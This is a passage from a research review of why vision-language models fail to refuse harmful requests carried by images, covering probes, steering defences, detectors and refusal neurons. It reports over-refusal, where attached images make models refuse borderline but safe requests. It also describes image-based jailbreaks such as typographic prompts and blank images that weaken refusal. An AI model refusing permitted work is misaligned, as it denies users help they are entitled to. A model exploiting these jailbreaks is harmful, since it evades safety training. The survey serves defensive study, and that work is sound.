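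Gentile and colleagues, by contrast, found that the singular vectors of CLIP's attention heads hardly changed when they fine-tuned the model on images of flowers, pets or birds. But their datasets were much smaller than ImageNet, and they compared weights, whereas Morelli and colleagues compared activations. Small weight changes across many layers can add up to a large change in the output. The Qwen Team also trained Qwen3-VL's encoder further, so a neuron for Nazi symbols in the original CLIP is at best a reason to look for something similar in Qwen3-VL's encoder.

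## What the language model receives from the encoder

Some VLMs refuse a harmful request in writing but answer when an image supplies the harmful part. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, compared the two cases on MM-SafetyBench, which covers 13 areas and presents each harmful request either as text alone or as a vaguer question with an image. On requests about illegal activity, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave harmful answers to 10.2% of the text versions, 25.1% of the versions with a generated picture, and 78.3% of those with a picture and written keywords. Across all areas, the averages were 49.2%, 45.4% and 70.5%, so pictures without words did not weaken refusal overall. The researchers counted every answer without a standard refusal phrase as harmful, which probably makes all these rates too high.

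There are two main explanations for why models answer requests with harmful images instead of refusing. In the weak-signal account, the image's harmful content reaches the language model too weakly to trigger a refusal. In the failure-to-refuse account, the language model represents the harm but answers anyway.

To test them, researchers have to choose where in the language model to measure. The activations at each token can contain information from earlier tokens, so those at the last token of the prompt can combine information from the image and the request. Most of the studies below use the activations at this last token. A probe trained on them may detect harm in the request, the image or both, and it isolates harm in the image only if the request gives no clue about whether the example is harmful.

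### Weaker signals from images

Zou and colleagues built pairs of inputs with similar content. One input in each pair contained a request and an image, and the other replaced the image with a caption written by the VLM. They then trained linear probes at each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B to tell safe inputs from unsafe ones.

| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | Accuracy in middle layers |
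|---|---|---|
| Captions | Captions | about 90% |
| Images | Images | about 65% |
| Captions | Images | about 60% |

In the last case, the probe labelled about 95% of the safe inputs and about 70% of the unsafe ones as safe. Zou and colleagues conclude that adding an image shifts activations towards the safe side, and call the result safety perception distortion.

A uniform shift in activations explains at most part of the lost accuracy. If images only moved all activations by the same amount, a probe trained on image inputs could recover that accuracy by adjusting its threshold, but such a probe recovered only about five points. Safe and unsafe inputs must therefore also overlap more when they contain images, at least as measured by a linear probe.

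To measure the shift, the researchers computed the direction from the average unsafe text input to the average safe one and compared it with the average change from text to image inputs. The cosine similarity was above 0.7 for harmful requests that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. Even blank images moved the activations somewhat in the safe direction.

This direction may represent refusal as much as harm, because a language model with safety training tends to refuse unsafe text and answer safe text. Zhao and colleagues found that text models have separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and that at the end of the full prompt, activations cluster by whether the model refuses. A shift "towards safe" at that position could just be a shift away from refusing.

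The repair that Zou and colleagues propose, ShiftDC, runs the model on both versions of an input. Let $x_{\text{img}}$ and $x_{\text{cap}}$ be the activations with the image and with the caption, and let $\hat s$ be the safe direction, scaled to length one. ShiftDC computes

$$x' = x_{\text{img}} - \big((x_{\text{img}} - x_{\text{cap}})\cdot \hat s\big)\,\hat s.$$

Taking the dot product of both sides with $\hat s$ gives $x' \cdot \hat s = x_{\text{cap}} \cdot \hat s$. The corrected activations have the caption's position along the direction between safe and unsafe, and keep everything else from the image. If the image activations are at 3 along this direction and the caption activations are at −2, the correction moves the image activations to −2.

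ShiftDC reduced the rate of harmful answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B from 70.5% to 43.6% on MM-SafetyBench requests with pictures and keywords, and from 62.4% to 8.5% on FigStep. Scores on general visual questions hardly changed.

ShiftDC can only work if the VLM can describe the harmful content. The model wrote the caption from the same kind of visual tokens, so the encoder and projector must have passed on enough information for it to describe the harm. The captioning prompt included the user's request, which may have drawn attention to the relevant details. Still, the problem seems to arise inside the language model, between the visual tokens and the decision to refuse.

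### Is the signal diluted in the projector?

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026, *Risk Awareness Injection*) computed the cosine similarity between the visual tokens in each layer of Qwen2-VL and the language model's input vectors for words such as "violence" and "pornography". The similarity was lower for harmful inputs that the model answered than for those it refused. In their ICML 2026 poster, they attribute the difference to risk signals being diluted during the projection from vision to language.

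Their layer-by-layer results don't fit that explanation well. The two groups hardly differed in the first layers, just after the visual tokens leave the projector, and differed more in deeper layers. If the projector had removed the signal from the inputs that the model answered, the groups should have differed from the start. The values in deeper layers are also hard to interpret, because the researchers compared them with the model's input word vectors. Activations change form from layer to layer, so a low similarity in a deep layer doesn't necessarily mean that information about risk is gone.

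The method they propose strengthens the supposed signal before the first layer of the language model. Let $h_v$ be a visual token, $u_k$ the vector for risk word $k$, and $s_{v,k}$ the cosine similarity between them. For each word whose similarity exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the method adds a small vector in that word's direction:

$$h'_v = h_v + \sum_{k:\, s_{v,k} > \tau} s_{v,k}\,\frac{u_k}{\lVert u_k \rVert}$$

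A token with a similarity of 0.08 to "fraud", for example, would receive a vector of length 0.08 in the direction of that word. Changing between 0.5% and 1% of the visual tokens was enough for an effective defence. On MM-SafetyBench, the share of harmful answers from LLaVA-1.6-7B fell from 49.42% to 3.62%, while its score on a test of general visual skills went from 42.9 to 42.8.

On another benchmark, the method also reduced LLaVA-1.6's rate of harmful answers to requests with blank images, from 12.87–82%, depending on the prompt style, to 0–6.63%. A blank image has no risk signal to restore, so the added vectors may signal danger to the language model regardless of the image. The general tests do not show whether the method also makes the model refuse safe images that resemble harmful ones.

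One set of results needs independent replication before anyone relies on it, because the results vary much less than separate measurements normally would. For DeepSeek-VL, the method reportedly reduces the rate of harmful answers to about 15.3% of the undefended rate in every combination of six kinds of harm and three kinds of image. For ShiftDC, the figure is always about 30%.

### Image harm in newer models

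In *SafeSteer*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a weaker harm signal for images than for text in Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. They used t-SNE to plot activations for 200 harmless and 200 harmful inputs in two dimensions. The harmful inputs formed a separate group, but those with the harm in a generated picture lay closer to the harmless inputs than those with a harmful text request and a blank image did. This suggests that the signal is weakened but not lost. The evidence is thin because it comes from looking at a plot with 50 inputs of each harmful type, and t-SNE does not reliably preserve distances between clusters.

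Before generation, SafeSteer adds a vector to inputs that it classifies as harmful, to make up for the weaker signal from images. This vector is the average activation for harmful images minus the average for harmful text. During generation, SafeSteer uses a linear probe to score candidate next words and favours safe ones.

If a weak image signal caused the harmful answers, the added vector should reduce them even without the word-scoring probe. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers to requests with generated pictures.

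| Model | No defence | Vector only | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 38.65 | 38.31 | 36.24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 23.04 | 4.14 | 2.16 |
| Qwen3-VL | 5.69 | 4.92 | 0.95 |

The vector made a large difference only in Qwen2.5-VL. In that model, it also reduced harmful answers to text requests with blank images from 10.96% to 1.55%, although those requests have no weak picture signal to repair. The formula is also puzzling, because the stated aim is to make the model treat harmful pictures more like harmful text, but adding the picture average minus the text average, as Zeng and colleagues write it, moves an input further from the activations for harmful text.

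### Blank images and openly harmful requests

A harmless image can make a vision-language model less likely to refuse a harmful request. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues paired each of 1,110 openly harmful text requests with a harmless image that the model did not need for its answer. They then replaced the image in several ways and measured how often LLaVA-1.5-7B gave an unsafe answer.

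| Input beside the harmful text | Unsafe answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Original harmless image | 61.53 |
| Image disturbed by noise | 57.21 |
| Blank image | 56.87 |
| Caption of the image | 5.52 |
| Nothing | 1.91 |

Adding an image made a large difference, mostly regardless of its content. In plots of the activations, inputs with images also fell in a different region from text-only inputs. Liu and colleagues argue that the language model learned to refuse in the text-only region, and that this ability does not fully carry over to inputs with images.

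Their defence, cross-modality representation manipulation (CMRM), estimates the effect of a meaningless image and removes it:

$$h' = h_{\text{img}} + (h_{\text{text}} - h_{\text{blank}})$$

When the user's image is blank, $h_{\text{img}}$ equals $h_{\text{blank}}$ and the result is $h_{\text{text}}$, so the model should behave as it does without an image. The results match this prediction. CMRM reduced unsafe answers with blank images to 1.24%, close to the 1.91% for text alone. With the original images, it reduced them to 3.15%. Accuracy on science questions fell by about two points.

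These images were harmless, so the model's failure to refuse cannot be due to harmful visual content being lost between the encoder and the language model. Either the image weakened the signal from the harmful text, or the model still recognised the harm in the text but did not refuse.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, argue that the model still recognises the harm. They used 7,290 openly harmful text requests and 3,000 ordinary requests, all with images. They sorted the harmful inputs by whether the model refused or answered, and compared all three groups at the last token in LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B.

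The main axis of variation in LLaVA-1.5-7B's activations separated ordinary requests from harmful ones, and the second separated harmful requests the model refused from those it answered. Linear probes identified all three groups almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers. The activations for answered harmful requests did not resemble those for ordinary requests, which suggests that the model did not represent them as safe.

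Many of the harmful answers also contained safety warnings, which Wei and colleagues take as another sign that the model recognised the harm. They found these warnings by searching for phrases such as "illegal" and "unethical", but also "please note that" and "it is essential to", which are common in harmless advice. The probes could also be partly detecting where a request came from, because all the ordinary requests came from one general dataset and all the harmful ones from safety benchmarks. This affects the comparison between refused and answered requests less, because both groups came from the same benchmarks.

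The interventions are stronger evidence. For each layer, Wei and colleagues computed a direction of length one, $d$, from the average refused request to the average answered one. They then measured how far adding the image moves an input along it:

$$r = (h_{\text{img}} - h_{\text{text}})\cdot d$$

They call $r$ the jailbreak-related shift. If $r$ makes up a large enough share of the image's total effect, their defence, JRS-Rem, replaces $h_{\text{img}}$ with $h_{\text{img}} - r\,d$, which returns the component along $d$ to its value without the image. JRS-Rem works much like ShiftDC, but it uses the direction between refused and answered requests instead of the one between unsafe and safe text, and it takes its reference from the request alone, without a caption.

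| Change to LLaVA-1.5-7B | Harmful answers on HADES (%) | Harmful answers on MM-SafetyBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9 | 81.4 |
| Half of the shift removed | 46.2 | 52.5 |
| Whole shift removed | 12.4 | 11.7 |
| Same amount removed along a random direction | 84.2 | 81.7 |

HADES is another benchmark of harmful requests with images. The reverse intervention also worked: moving refused requests along $d$ made the model answer between 67.7% and 80.1% of them, compared with at most 1.6% for a random direction. Removing the shift left scores on two general benchmarks unchanged and lowered a third by half a point. Because changing the direction altered refusal selectively, it qualifies as a used feature in the language model. It also worked across kinds of harm, since a direction computed only from requests about violence reduced harmful answers about self-harm from 80.0% to 7.6%.

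However, it represents the difference between refusing and answering, not harm, because Wei and colleagues computed it from two groups of harmful requests that differed in how the model responded. The result shows that the image pushes the model away from refusal, but not whether the model has detected anything harmful in the image.

Further tests show that image content does reach the language model. Wei and colleagues added different amounts of noise to harmful pictures from HADES. With less noise, the shift was larger and LLaVA-1.5 answered the harmful request more often. It may have refused less because a relevant picture makes a request look more like an ordinary question about an image.

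The problem is much smaller in newer models. Without any defence, Qwen3-VL-8B gave harmful answers to only 2.4% of the HADES requests and 6.0% of those from MM-SafetyBench. The training of newer models may therefore have largely removed the weakness found in LLaVA-1.5, at least for openly harmful text.

### Harm in the text and harm in the image

Zou et al. and Wei et al. disagree partly because they used different data. Zou et al. used requests in which the image supplies the harmful part. For example, they changed a request that names hacking into a request to demonstrate "this activity", with a picture of someone at a computer. Wei et al. kept the harmful wording and added an image.

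Wei and colleagues see two problems with moving harmful content from the text into the image. The text becomes vaguer when the image changes, so a harmful answer may result from the wording rather than the image. Many kinds of harm are also hard to show in a picture. A picture can clearly show a bomb, but a picture of a person at a laptop may not show whether they are committing fraud or doing their accounts. If a probe fails on such an image, the cause may be a lack of evidence in the image rather than information lost in the encoder or projector.

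When the text is openly harmful, by contrast, a probe at the last token can recognise the harm from the words alone, so its success is not evidence that the model represents harmful images. Both accounts could be right about their own data. Models may often recognise harmful text next to an image and still answer, and may also represent harm less clearly when only the image shows it.

Wei and colleagues tested several defences on both kinds of input. Besides ShiftDC and CMRM, they tested ECSO, which replaces the image with a caption, and AdaShield, which adds a safety instruction to the prompt. The first two numeric columns show the percentage of harmful answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B on HADES, and the last column shows its score on MME, a benchmark of general visual questions.

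| Defence | Harm in the text | Harm in the image | MME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9 | 67.0 | 1,754.9 |
| ShiftDC | 72.9 | 60.4 | 1,573.0 |
| CMRM | 74.5 | 52.6 | 679.8 |
| ECSO | 31.6 | 44.1 | 1,505.9 |
| AdaShield | 29.0 | 35.2 | 1,292.3 |
| JRS-Rem | 12.4 | 35.3 | 1,754.9 |

JRS-Rem was clearly the best defence when the text was harmful, but no better than a safety instruction when the harm was in the image. This would be expected if failure to refuse explains more of the problem for harmful text than for harmful images. The pattern doesn't hold for every model. In InternVL-Chat-19B, JRS-Rem reduced harmful answers from 67.7% to 3.6% when the harm was in the image.

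ECSO's result supports ShiftDC's conclusion. Replacing the image with a caption reduced harmful answers to image-borne requests from 67.0% to 44.1%, so LLaVA-1.5 could describe at least some harm that it did not act on when given the image itself. However, the images also contained written keywords, so the model may have read those instead of recognising the harm in the scene.

ShiftDC performed much worse here than in the tests by Zou and colleagues. Wei and colleagues took its safe direction from MM-SafetyBench. ShiftDC did better on openly harmful requests from that benchmark, reducing harmful answers from 81.4% to 45.7%, so the direction may be partly specific to the dataset.

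CMRM's low MME score suggests general damage to the model, but Liu and colleagues did not find such damage. The two teams may have applied different corrections, because Liu and colleagues write the correction with opposite signs in two formulas.

ContraSafe-VL, Wu and colleagues' collection of safety examples, could help separate the two accounts. It includes 10,115 pairs of safe and unsafe inputs with identical text but different images, so a probe at the last token could tell them apart only by using the image. If the probe succeeded on unsafe inputs that the model answers, the model would be failing to use a signal it has. If the probe failed, but one on captions of the same images succeeded, the signal would be weakening inside the language model. Researchers would have to control for image source, since Wu and colleagues took images from LLaVA's training data only for safe inputs.

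### Recognising a swastika and calling it unsafe

A model can also recognise what an image shows without judging it harmful. Qu, Backes and Zhang (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts*, tested the two abilities separately. They divided the category definitions of UnsafeBench into 75 concepts, such as swastikas, sexual harassment and assault, and used CLIP to find the 50 closest unsafe images for each. Three experts checked all 3,750 results and kept the 1,567 images that clearly showed the intended concept. These images form the UnsafeConcepts dataset.

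The researchers tested recognition by asking eight VLMs to choose the right concept from four options, and judgement by asking whether the image was safe in a general setting, such as viewing on social media. Most of the models recognised the concepts well but sometimes called them safe. LLaVA-7B scored 0.93 on recognition and 0.37 on judgement. The open models also judged the same concepts differently in images and in text.

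LLaVA-7B's low judgement score cannot be due to a general loss of visual information before the language model, because the model needed that information to choose the right concept. But the recognition score may be somewhat inflated. The dataset contains only images that CLIP matched with the concept's name, and LLaVA's encoder is itself a CLIP model, so images whose harm CLIP represents poorly were less likely to be included. The four options also included the concept's name, so the model did not have to supply it.

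These results do not fully support either account. The model receives and recognises the content, but a model that labels an image of self-harm as safe has not identified it as harmful. It has not connected the concept to a safety standard, which a language model may apply more readily to the words "self-harm" than to a picture of it.

To strengthen that link, Qu and colleagues trained models with PPO, the reinforcement-learning method Bachu and colleagues used. Each model answered questions about whether safe and unsafe concepts were acceptable, and a classifier rewarded correct answers. Training also encouraged varied answers and penalised drift from the original model. No one had to write or rank example answers. Qu and colleagues report that PPO improved judgement on images more than supervised fine-tuning or direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.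 They also report that it preserved general abilities and generalised better to two outside datasets.

### Detecting harm from hidden states and from CLIP

Some detectors flag harmful inputs from the language model's activations, also called its hidden states, before the model answers. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, convert the last token's activations in each layer into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. They then measure how closely these scores match a vector $r$ that has a 1 for refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and a 0 for all others:

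$$F_\ell = \cos(h_\ell W,\; r)$$

Here $W$ is the matrix that turns the model's final activations into word scores. The detector uses a few safe and unsafe examples to find the layers that separate the two best, then adds up the signal across those layers. It requires no training.

Jiang and colleagues found that the refusal signal was weaker for indirect harmful requests than for direct ones, and that it peaked in later layers. The peak moved to even later layers when those indirect requests included generated images. Models gave harmful answers more often when the peak came late. These results are compatible with both accounts because the signal reflects the model's tendency to refuse, not its recognition of harm.

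The researchers compared HiddenDetect with other detectors, including MirrorCheck and CIDER, which rely on embeddings from image encoders such as CLIP. The table gives the AUC for two sets of image-based requests.

| VLM | Detector | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | HiddenDetect | 0.997 | 0.846 |
| LLaVA | MirrorCheck | 0.860 | 0.725 |
| LLaVA | CIDER | 0.850 | 0.713 |
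| Qwen-VL | HiddenDetect | 0.910 | 0.764 |
| Qwen-VL | MirrorCheck | 0.776 | 0.660 |
| Qwen-VL | CIDER | 0.764 | 0.650 |

HiddenDetect did better in every case, but this does not show that harm first becomes detectable in the language model. MirrorCheck and CIDER were designed to find images altered to mislead a model, and an unaltered picture of violence would give them little to detect. HiddenDetect also uses the request after the model has combined it with the image. Its AUC for LLaVA was 0.976 on FigStep's text requests but 0.846 on the images, so it too detected harm less well in images.

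Classifiers trained to find harm in CLIP embeddings are a fairer comparison. UnsafeBench tested one such classifier, trained on real sexual images, and found that it also detected much of the sexual content in AI-generated images. CLIP's output therefore contains a usable signal for at least one kind of harm.

Detectors that use hidden states vary more in how well they generalise. The probes that Zou and colleagues trained on text fell from about 90% accuracy to about 60% on images. By contrast, the direction that Wei and colleagues computed from openly harmful text had an AUC above 0.85 in the middle and deep layers when the harm was only in the image. But this AUC measures how well the direction separates requests the model refused from those it answered, not harmful inputs from safe ones. Wei and colleagues also mention representational contrastive scoring, a 2026 detector that contrasts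 the hidden states of benign and malicious inputs.

CLIP embeddings and the language model's hidden states are probably useful for different purposes. CLIP embeddings can reveal harm visible in the image itself, such as nudity. Hidden states can also reveal harm that depends on the request, and they may make relations within a scene easier to detect, as in Zhou's study of workers near excavators. To find where a signal for harmful images first becomes usable, researchers would have to train the same kind of probe at the encoder's output, after the projector and in each layer of the language model, using the same images and pairing each one with the same harmless request.

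## What makes a vision-language model refuse

A vision-language model can refuse because of the request, because of the image, or because of what the two mean together. A single refusal rate doesn't distinguish these causes. Researchers can separate them by varying the image and the request independently.

### Separating image, request and combination

*Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) uses four versions of each test case for this purpose. One of its images shows bears beside shallow water. A user might ask what the animals are doing, or how to get closer for a better photo. The second question is harmless on its own, but a helpful answer could put this user in danger. The other two versions could pair the same questions with a matching photograph of ducks in a park.

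| | "What are they doing?" | "How can I get closer for a better photo?" |
|---|---|---|
| Ducks | Answer | Answer |
| Bears | Answer | Refuse or warn |

Lee and colleagues measure how strongly a model leans towards refusing with a margin $R$. They take the average log-probability of several refusal openings and subtract the average log-probability of several openings that comply, so a positive $R$ means that the model favours refusal. If $d$ and $b$ are the ducks and the bears, and $w$ and $c$ are the questions about what they are doing and about getting closer, the four margins are

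$$R(d,w)=R_0,\quad R(b,w)=R_0+\tau,\quad R(d,c)=R_0+\rho,\quad R(b,c)=R_0+\tau+\rho+\xi.$$

Here $\tau$ is the effect of the image, $\rho$ is the effect of the request, and $\xi$ is their interaction, which is whatever the separate effects leave unexplained. Solving for the interaction gives

$$\xi = R(b,c)-R(b,w)-R(d,c)+R(d,w).$$

Suppose the margin is −4 for ducks and −3 for bears with the harmless question, and −3.5 for ducks and 2 for bears with the question about getting closer. The image then contributes 1, the request 0.5 and their interaction 4.5, so the interaction accounts for most of the rise from −4 to 2. Lee and colleagues do not report average sizes for the three effects.

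Because the encoder never receives the question, the interaction can arise only in the language model.

The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure refusal. Refusal rates can't exceed 100%, so if a harmful request alone produces 95% refusal, a harmful image can add at most 5 percentage points. On this scale, the interaction may be negative even if both sources of harm affect whether the model refuses.

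### Ten models in 24 conditions

Li and colleagues varied images and requests on a larger scale with a benchmark called VISAFE-EVAL. It contains 472 harmful requests, each with eight image conditions:

- no image
- a blank image
- random noise
- an ordinary photograph from COCO
- a picture related to the harmful request
- the harmful request written in an image, in three different styles

The accompanying text was either the harmful request itself, an unrelated safe question, or a neutral query for the steps of the pictured activity. This gave 24 combinations and about 11,300 inputs per model. The ten models had between 2 and 32 billion parameters, and their developers describe four of them as natively multimodal. GPT-4o classified each answer as a refusal or not.

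The table shows refusal rates in per cent. In the last column, the image contains the written request in plain type.

| Model | Harmful request, ordinary photo | Harmful request, harmful image | Safe question, ordinary photo | Safe question, harmful image | Neutral query, harmful image | Neutral query, written request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.9 | 76.9 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 62.1 | 78.8 |
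| Qwen3-VL-2B | 99.3 | 95.6 | 37.1 | 41.6 | 56.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99.8 | 98.1 | 17.7 | 25.4 | 89.2 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 99.2 | 96.8 | 8.8 | 24.8 | 88.7 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.9 | 98.1 | 10.8 | 17.5 | 93.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 97.5 | 10.8 | 17.5 | 50.8 | 93.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 94.2 | 91.5 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 92.7 | 87.4 | 7.1 | 8.4 | 55.4 | 87.1 |
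| Gemma-4-31B | 99.5 | 99.5 | 19.2 | 17.4 | 89.1 | 99.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 77.3 | 67.8 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 61.7 |

Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on the text, and that harmful images alone rarely trigger it. They kept only requests that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text, which partly explains the high refusal rates for harmful text. They did not select the images this way.

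The low refusal rates for safe questions are also weak evidence that models ignore harmful images. If a user attaches a picture of a fight and asks for a pancake recipe, the model should give the recipe. Li and colleagues count refusals in this condition as over-refusal, so the range of 3.5% to 41.6% measures how often models refuse by mistake, and a model that recognises the fight perfectly could score zero.

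Most of that over-refusal doesn't depend on harmful content either. On average, the ten models refused 2.6% of safe questions without an image, 13.9% with an ordinary photograph and 18.0% with a harmful image. Some models may have treated the question as being about the photograph and replied that they couldn't answer it.

Four of these conditions form a design like that of Lee and colleagues, except that the harmful request is harmful on its own. These are the average refusal rates in per cent:

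| | Safe question | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photo | 13.9 | 95.0 |
| Harmful image | 18.0 | 90.9 |

Harmful requests raise refusal by 81.1 points, harmful images raise it by 4.1, and the interaction is −8.2. Part of the negative interaction arises because refusal can't exceed 100%, but harmful images also lowered refusal of harmful requests in nine of the ten models, with no change in the tenth. This may be because the harmful images were relevant to the request and the ordinary photographs were not. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, refusal fell from 90.7% without an image to 76.9% with a harmful one. In about half of the cases where the model switched to answering, it mentioned the image first.

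The neutral query is a better test of whether models use harmful images, because the picture determines what the user is asking for. Four of the ten models refused about 90% of the harmful images, which suggests that they detect harm in pictures and act on it. But Li and colleagues do not report how often the models refused the neutral query when it was paired with an ordinary photograph. Some models might decline to list steps for any picture that shows no clear activity, which would inflate the refusal rates for harmful images.

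Qwen3.5-9B refused 93.4% of the harmful images, but its thinking variant, which reasons before it answers, refused 50.8%. Both probably use the same vision encoder, in which case the 43-point difference must come from the language model.

All ten models refused written requests more often than pictures. Li and colleagues infer that refusal depends on how much harmful text a model can read from the image. Another possible reason is that the written request states the harm exactly, while a picture often leaves it ambiguous.

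### Attaching an irrelevant image

An image can change whether a model refuses a request, even when the image contains no information about the request. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to the same requests with and without a blank white image. The requests were 100 neutral instructions, 100 borderline requests that sound harmful but are safe, and 100 harmful requests. The arrows in the table show the change from adding the image.

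| Model | Neutral requests refused (%) | Borderline requests refused (%) | Harmful requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 63 | 18 → 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 → 2 | 12 → 46 | 6 → 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 → 14 | 11 → 34 | 11 → 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 → 2 | 16 → 13 | 14 → 13 |

Refusal of borderline requests rose by 23 to 51 points in three of the four commercial models, and by 28 to 32 points in three separate runs of the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-8B on their own servers without a moderation filter, so an outside filter cannot have caused its increase.

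The first set of borderline requests covered only deception and harassment because it came from the start of a file sorted by topic. A repeat experiment tested the three affected commercial models on 300 requests from all ten topics in the benchmark. Seventeen of the 30 comparisons by model and topic remained significant after a very strict correction for multiple testing.

The blank image is the same for every request, so the encoder cannot cause the difference between neutral and borderline requests. The language model seems to apply a stricter standard to sensitive requests when an image is present. Zhang and colleagues found that this standard varies between uninformative images. Refusal was 22 points higher with a black image than with a white one in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and 28 points higher with an image of a typed caption about a mountain landscape than with a blank one in Claude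 Sonnet 4.6. A stricter standard might be reasonable if users attach images more often to risky requests, but it should then be the same for all uninformative images.

Larger blank images also had a larger effect. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 54% of borderline requests without an image, 73% with a small blank image and 86% with a large one. Input length doesn't explain the increase, because irrelevant text with about as many tokens as the large image left the refusal rate at 54%. Telling the three affected commercial models to ignore the image removed only 6 to 12 percentage points of their increase in refusals. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly reacted to a blank image, but its refusal rate on borderline requests rose from 14% to 40% when a system message mentioned a nonexistent attached file.

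Other models become less cautious when given a blank image. In Pixtral-12B, it raised the share of harmful requests answered from 48% to 81%. LLaVA-1.5 also became less cautious, as it did in the earlier experiments where blank images weakened its refusal of harmful text. Two older Qwen models did not significantly change how often they refused borderline requests, so the effect differs even between generations of one model family.

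These results complicate any comparison between a harmful image and no image, since the difference includes the effect of attaching any image. A matched safe image is a better baseline. For example, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 85.6% of the harmful requests in VISAFE-EVAL without an image, 95.6% with a harmful image, 95.6% with a blank image and 99.3% with an ordinary photograph. The increase with a harmful image is therefore not evidence that the model responded to the harmful content.

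### Neurons that control refusal of text

Li and colleagues also searched the ten language models for neurons that cause refusal. Testing neurons one at a time can miss backup neurons that take over only when others stop working, so the researchers silenced the neurons they had found and repeated the search. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they found 76, 22 and 7 neurons over three rounds.

The text search used 900 harmful requests and 900 safe ones. The visual search used the neutral query with VISAFE-DETECT, a set of 2,417 harmful and 2,417 safe images. The visual search covered one more type of neuron than the text search but found far fewer neurons. The table shows how many neurons each search found and how removing all the text neurons or all the visual neurons at once changed refusal, in percentage points.

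| Model | Text neurons | Visual neurons | Harmful text, text neurons removed | Harmful image only, text neurons removed | Harmful image only, visual neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 1 | −72.0 | −24.5 | +6.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 | 4 | −87.0 | −26.3 | +24.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 | 3 | −11.1 | −14.5 | +7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 | 1 | −27.0 | −25.6 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 9 | −8.0 | −32.7 | +1.5 |
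| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 130 | 8 | −40.0 | −9.2 | +5.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82 | 5 | −43.1 | −13.6 | −2.1 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 | 9 | −48.9 | −24.3 | −6.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 123 | 0 | −26.7 | −26.4 | – |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51 | 0 | −65.0 | +0.2 | – |

Removing the text neurons lowered refusal by an average of 43 points for harmful text and 20 points when only the image was harmful. It barely affected general abilities, with perplexity rising by at most 7.4% and MMLU accuracy changing by no more than 0.3 points in the seven models tested. These neurons therefore meet the selective-change standard for used features, and they help produce refusals of images as well as text. In Qwen3.5-9B, removing them affected image refusals much more than text refusals.

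The neurons could be part of a shared mechanism for producing refusals rather than detectors of harm, because Li and colleagues measured them at the last token, where the model has already combined the image and the request. That mechanism does not account for all refusals, since about 70% of the refusals of harmful images remained after the text neurons were removed.

In some models, the neurons affect the wording of refusals more than the decision to refuse. On a separate set of 200 harmful text requests, removing Gemma-4-31B's text neurons reduced the rate of standard refusal phrases such as "I cannot" by 23.5 points, but the refusal rate judged by GPT-4o fell by only 2 points. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the two rates fell by similar amounts, 22.5 and 21 points.

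### The few visual neurons

Removing the visual neurons had no consistent effect on VISAFE-EVAL, where refusal rose in six models and fell in two. Li and colleagues found no visual neurons in Gemma-4-31B, although more than 90% of its answers to the harmful images used in the search contained standard refusal phrases. They also found none in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, but that result is uninformative because the model refused only 5.7% of those images, which left almost no refusals to explain.

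Removing the visual neurons lowered refusal of held-out VISAFE-DETECT images by a median of 17 points in the eight models that had any. Removing the text neurons had a similar effect on held-out requests from their own sources, with a median drop of 18 points. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a single visual neuron accounted for a 40-point drop. Refusal of these images was therefore concentrated in very few neurons, but removing them didn't have the same effect on other images.

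Li and colleagues suggest that the neurons respond to surface features of the images used in the search. This is plausible because the harmful and safe images in VISAFE-DETECT come from different sources, and one collection, BeaverTails-V, supplies 82.5% of the harmful ones.

The transfer test was also harder for the visual neurons than for the text neurons. Most harmful images in VISAFE-DETECT are real photographs, whereas those in VISAFE-EVAL are mostly generated. The text neurons were only tested on another set of written requests. Searching with both photographs and generated images from several collections might find visual neurons that transfer better.

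The search covered only the language model, so it cannot rule out a dedicated harm feature in the encoder. The projector and the language model could spread that feature's signal over thousands of neurons, each with little effect alone.

### Does visual safety need fifty directions?

Li and colleagues argue that text safety is concentrated in about five directions in the language model's activations, while visual safety needs at least fifty. They looked for the directions that best separate harmful from safe inputs in one layer, removed more and more of them, and counted standard refusal phrases. They also removed random directions, but only for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table shows the change in that model's refusal rate in percentage points.

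| Directions removed | Visual | Random | Difference | Text | Random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30 | −5 | −25 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
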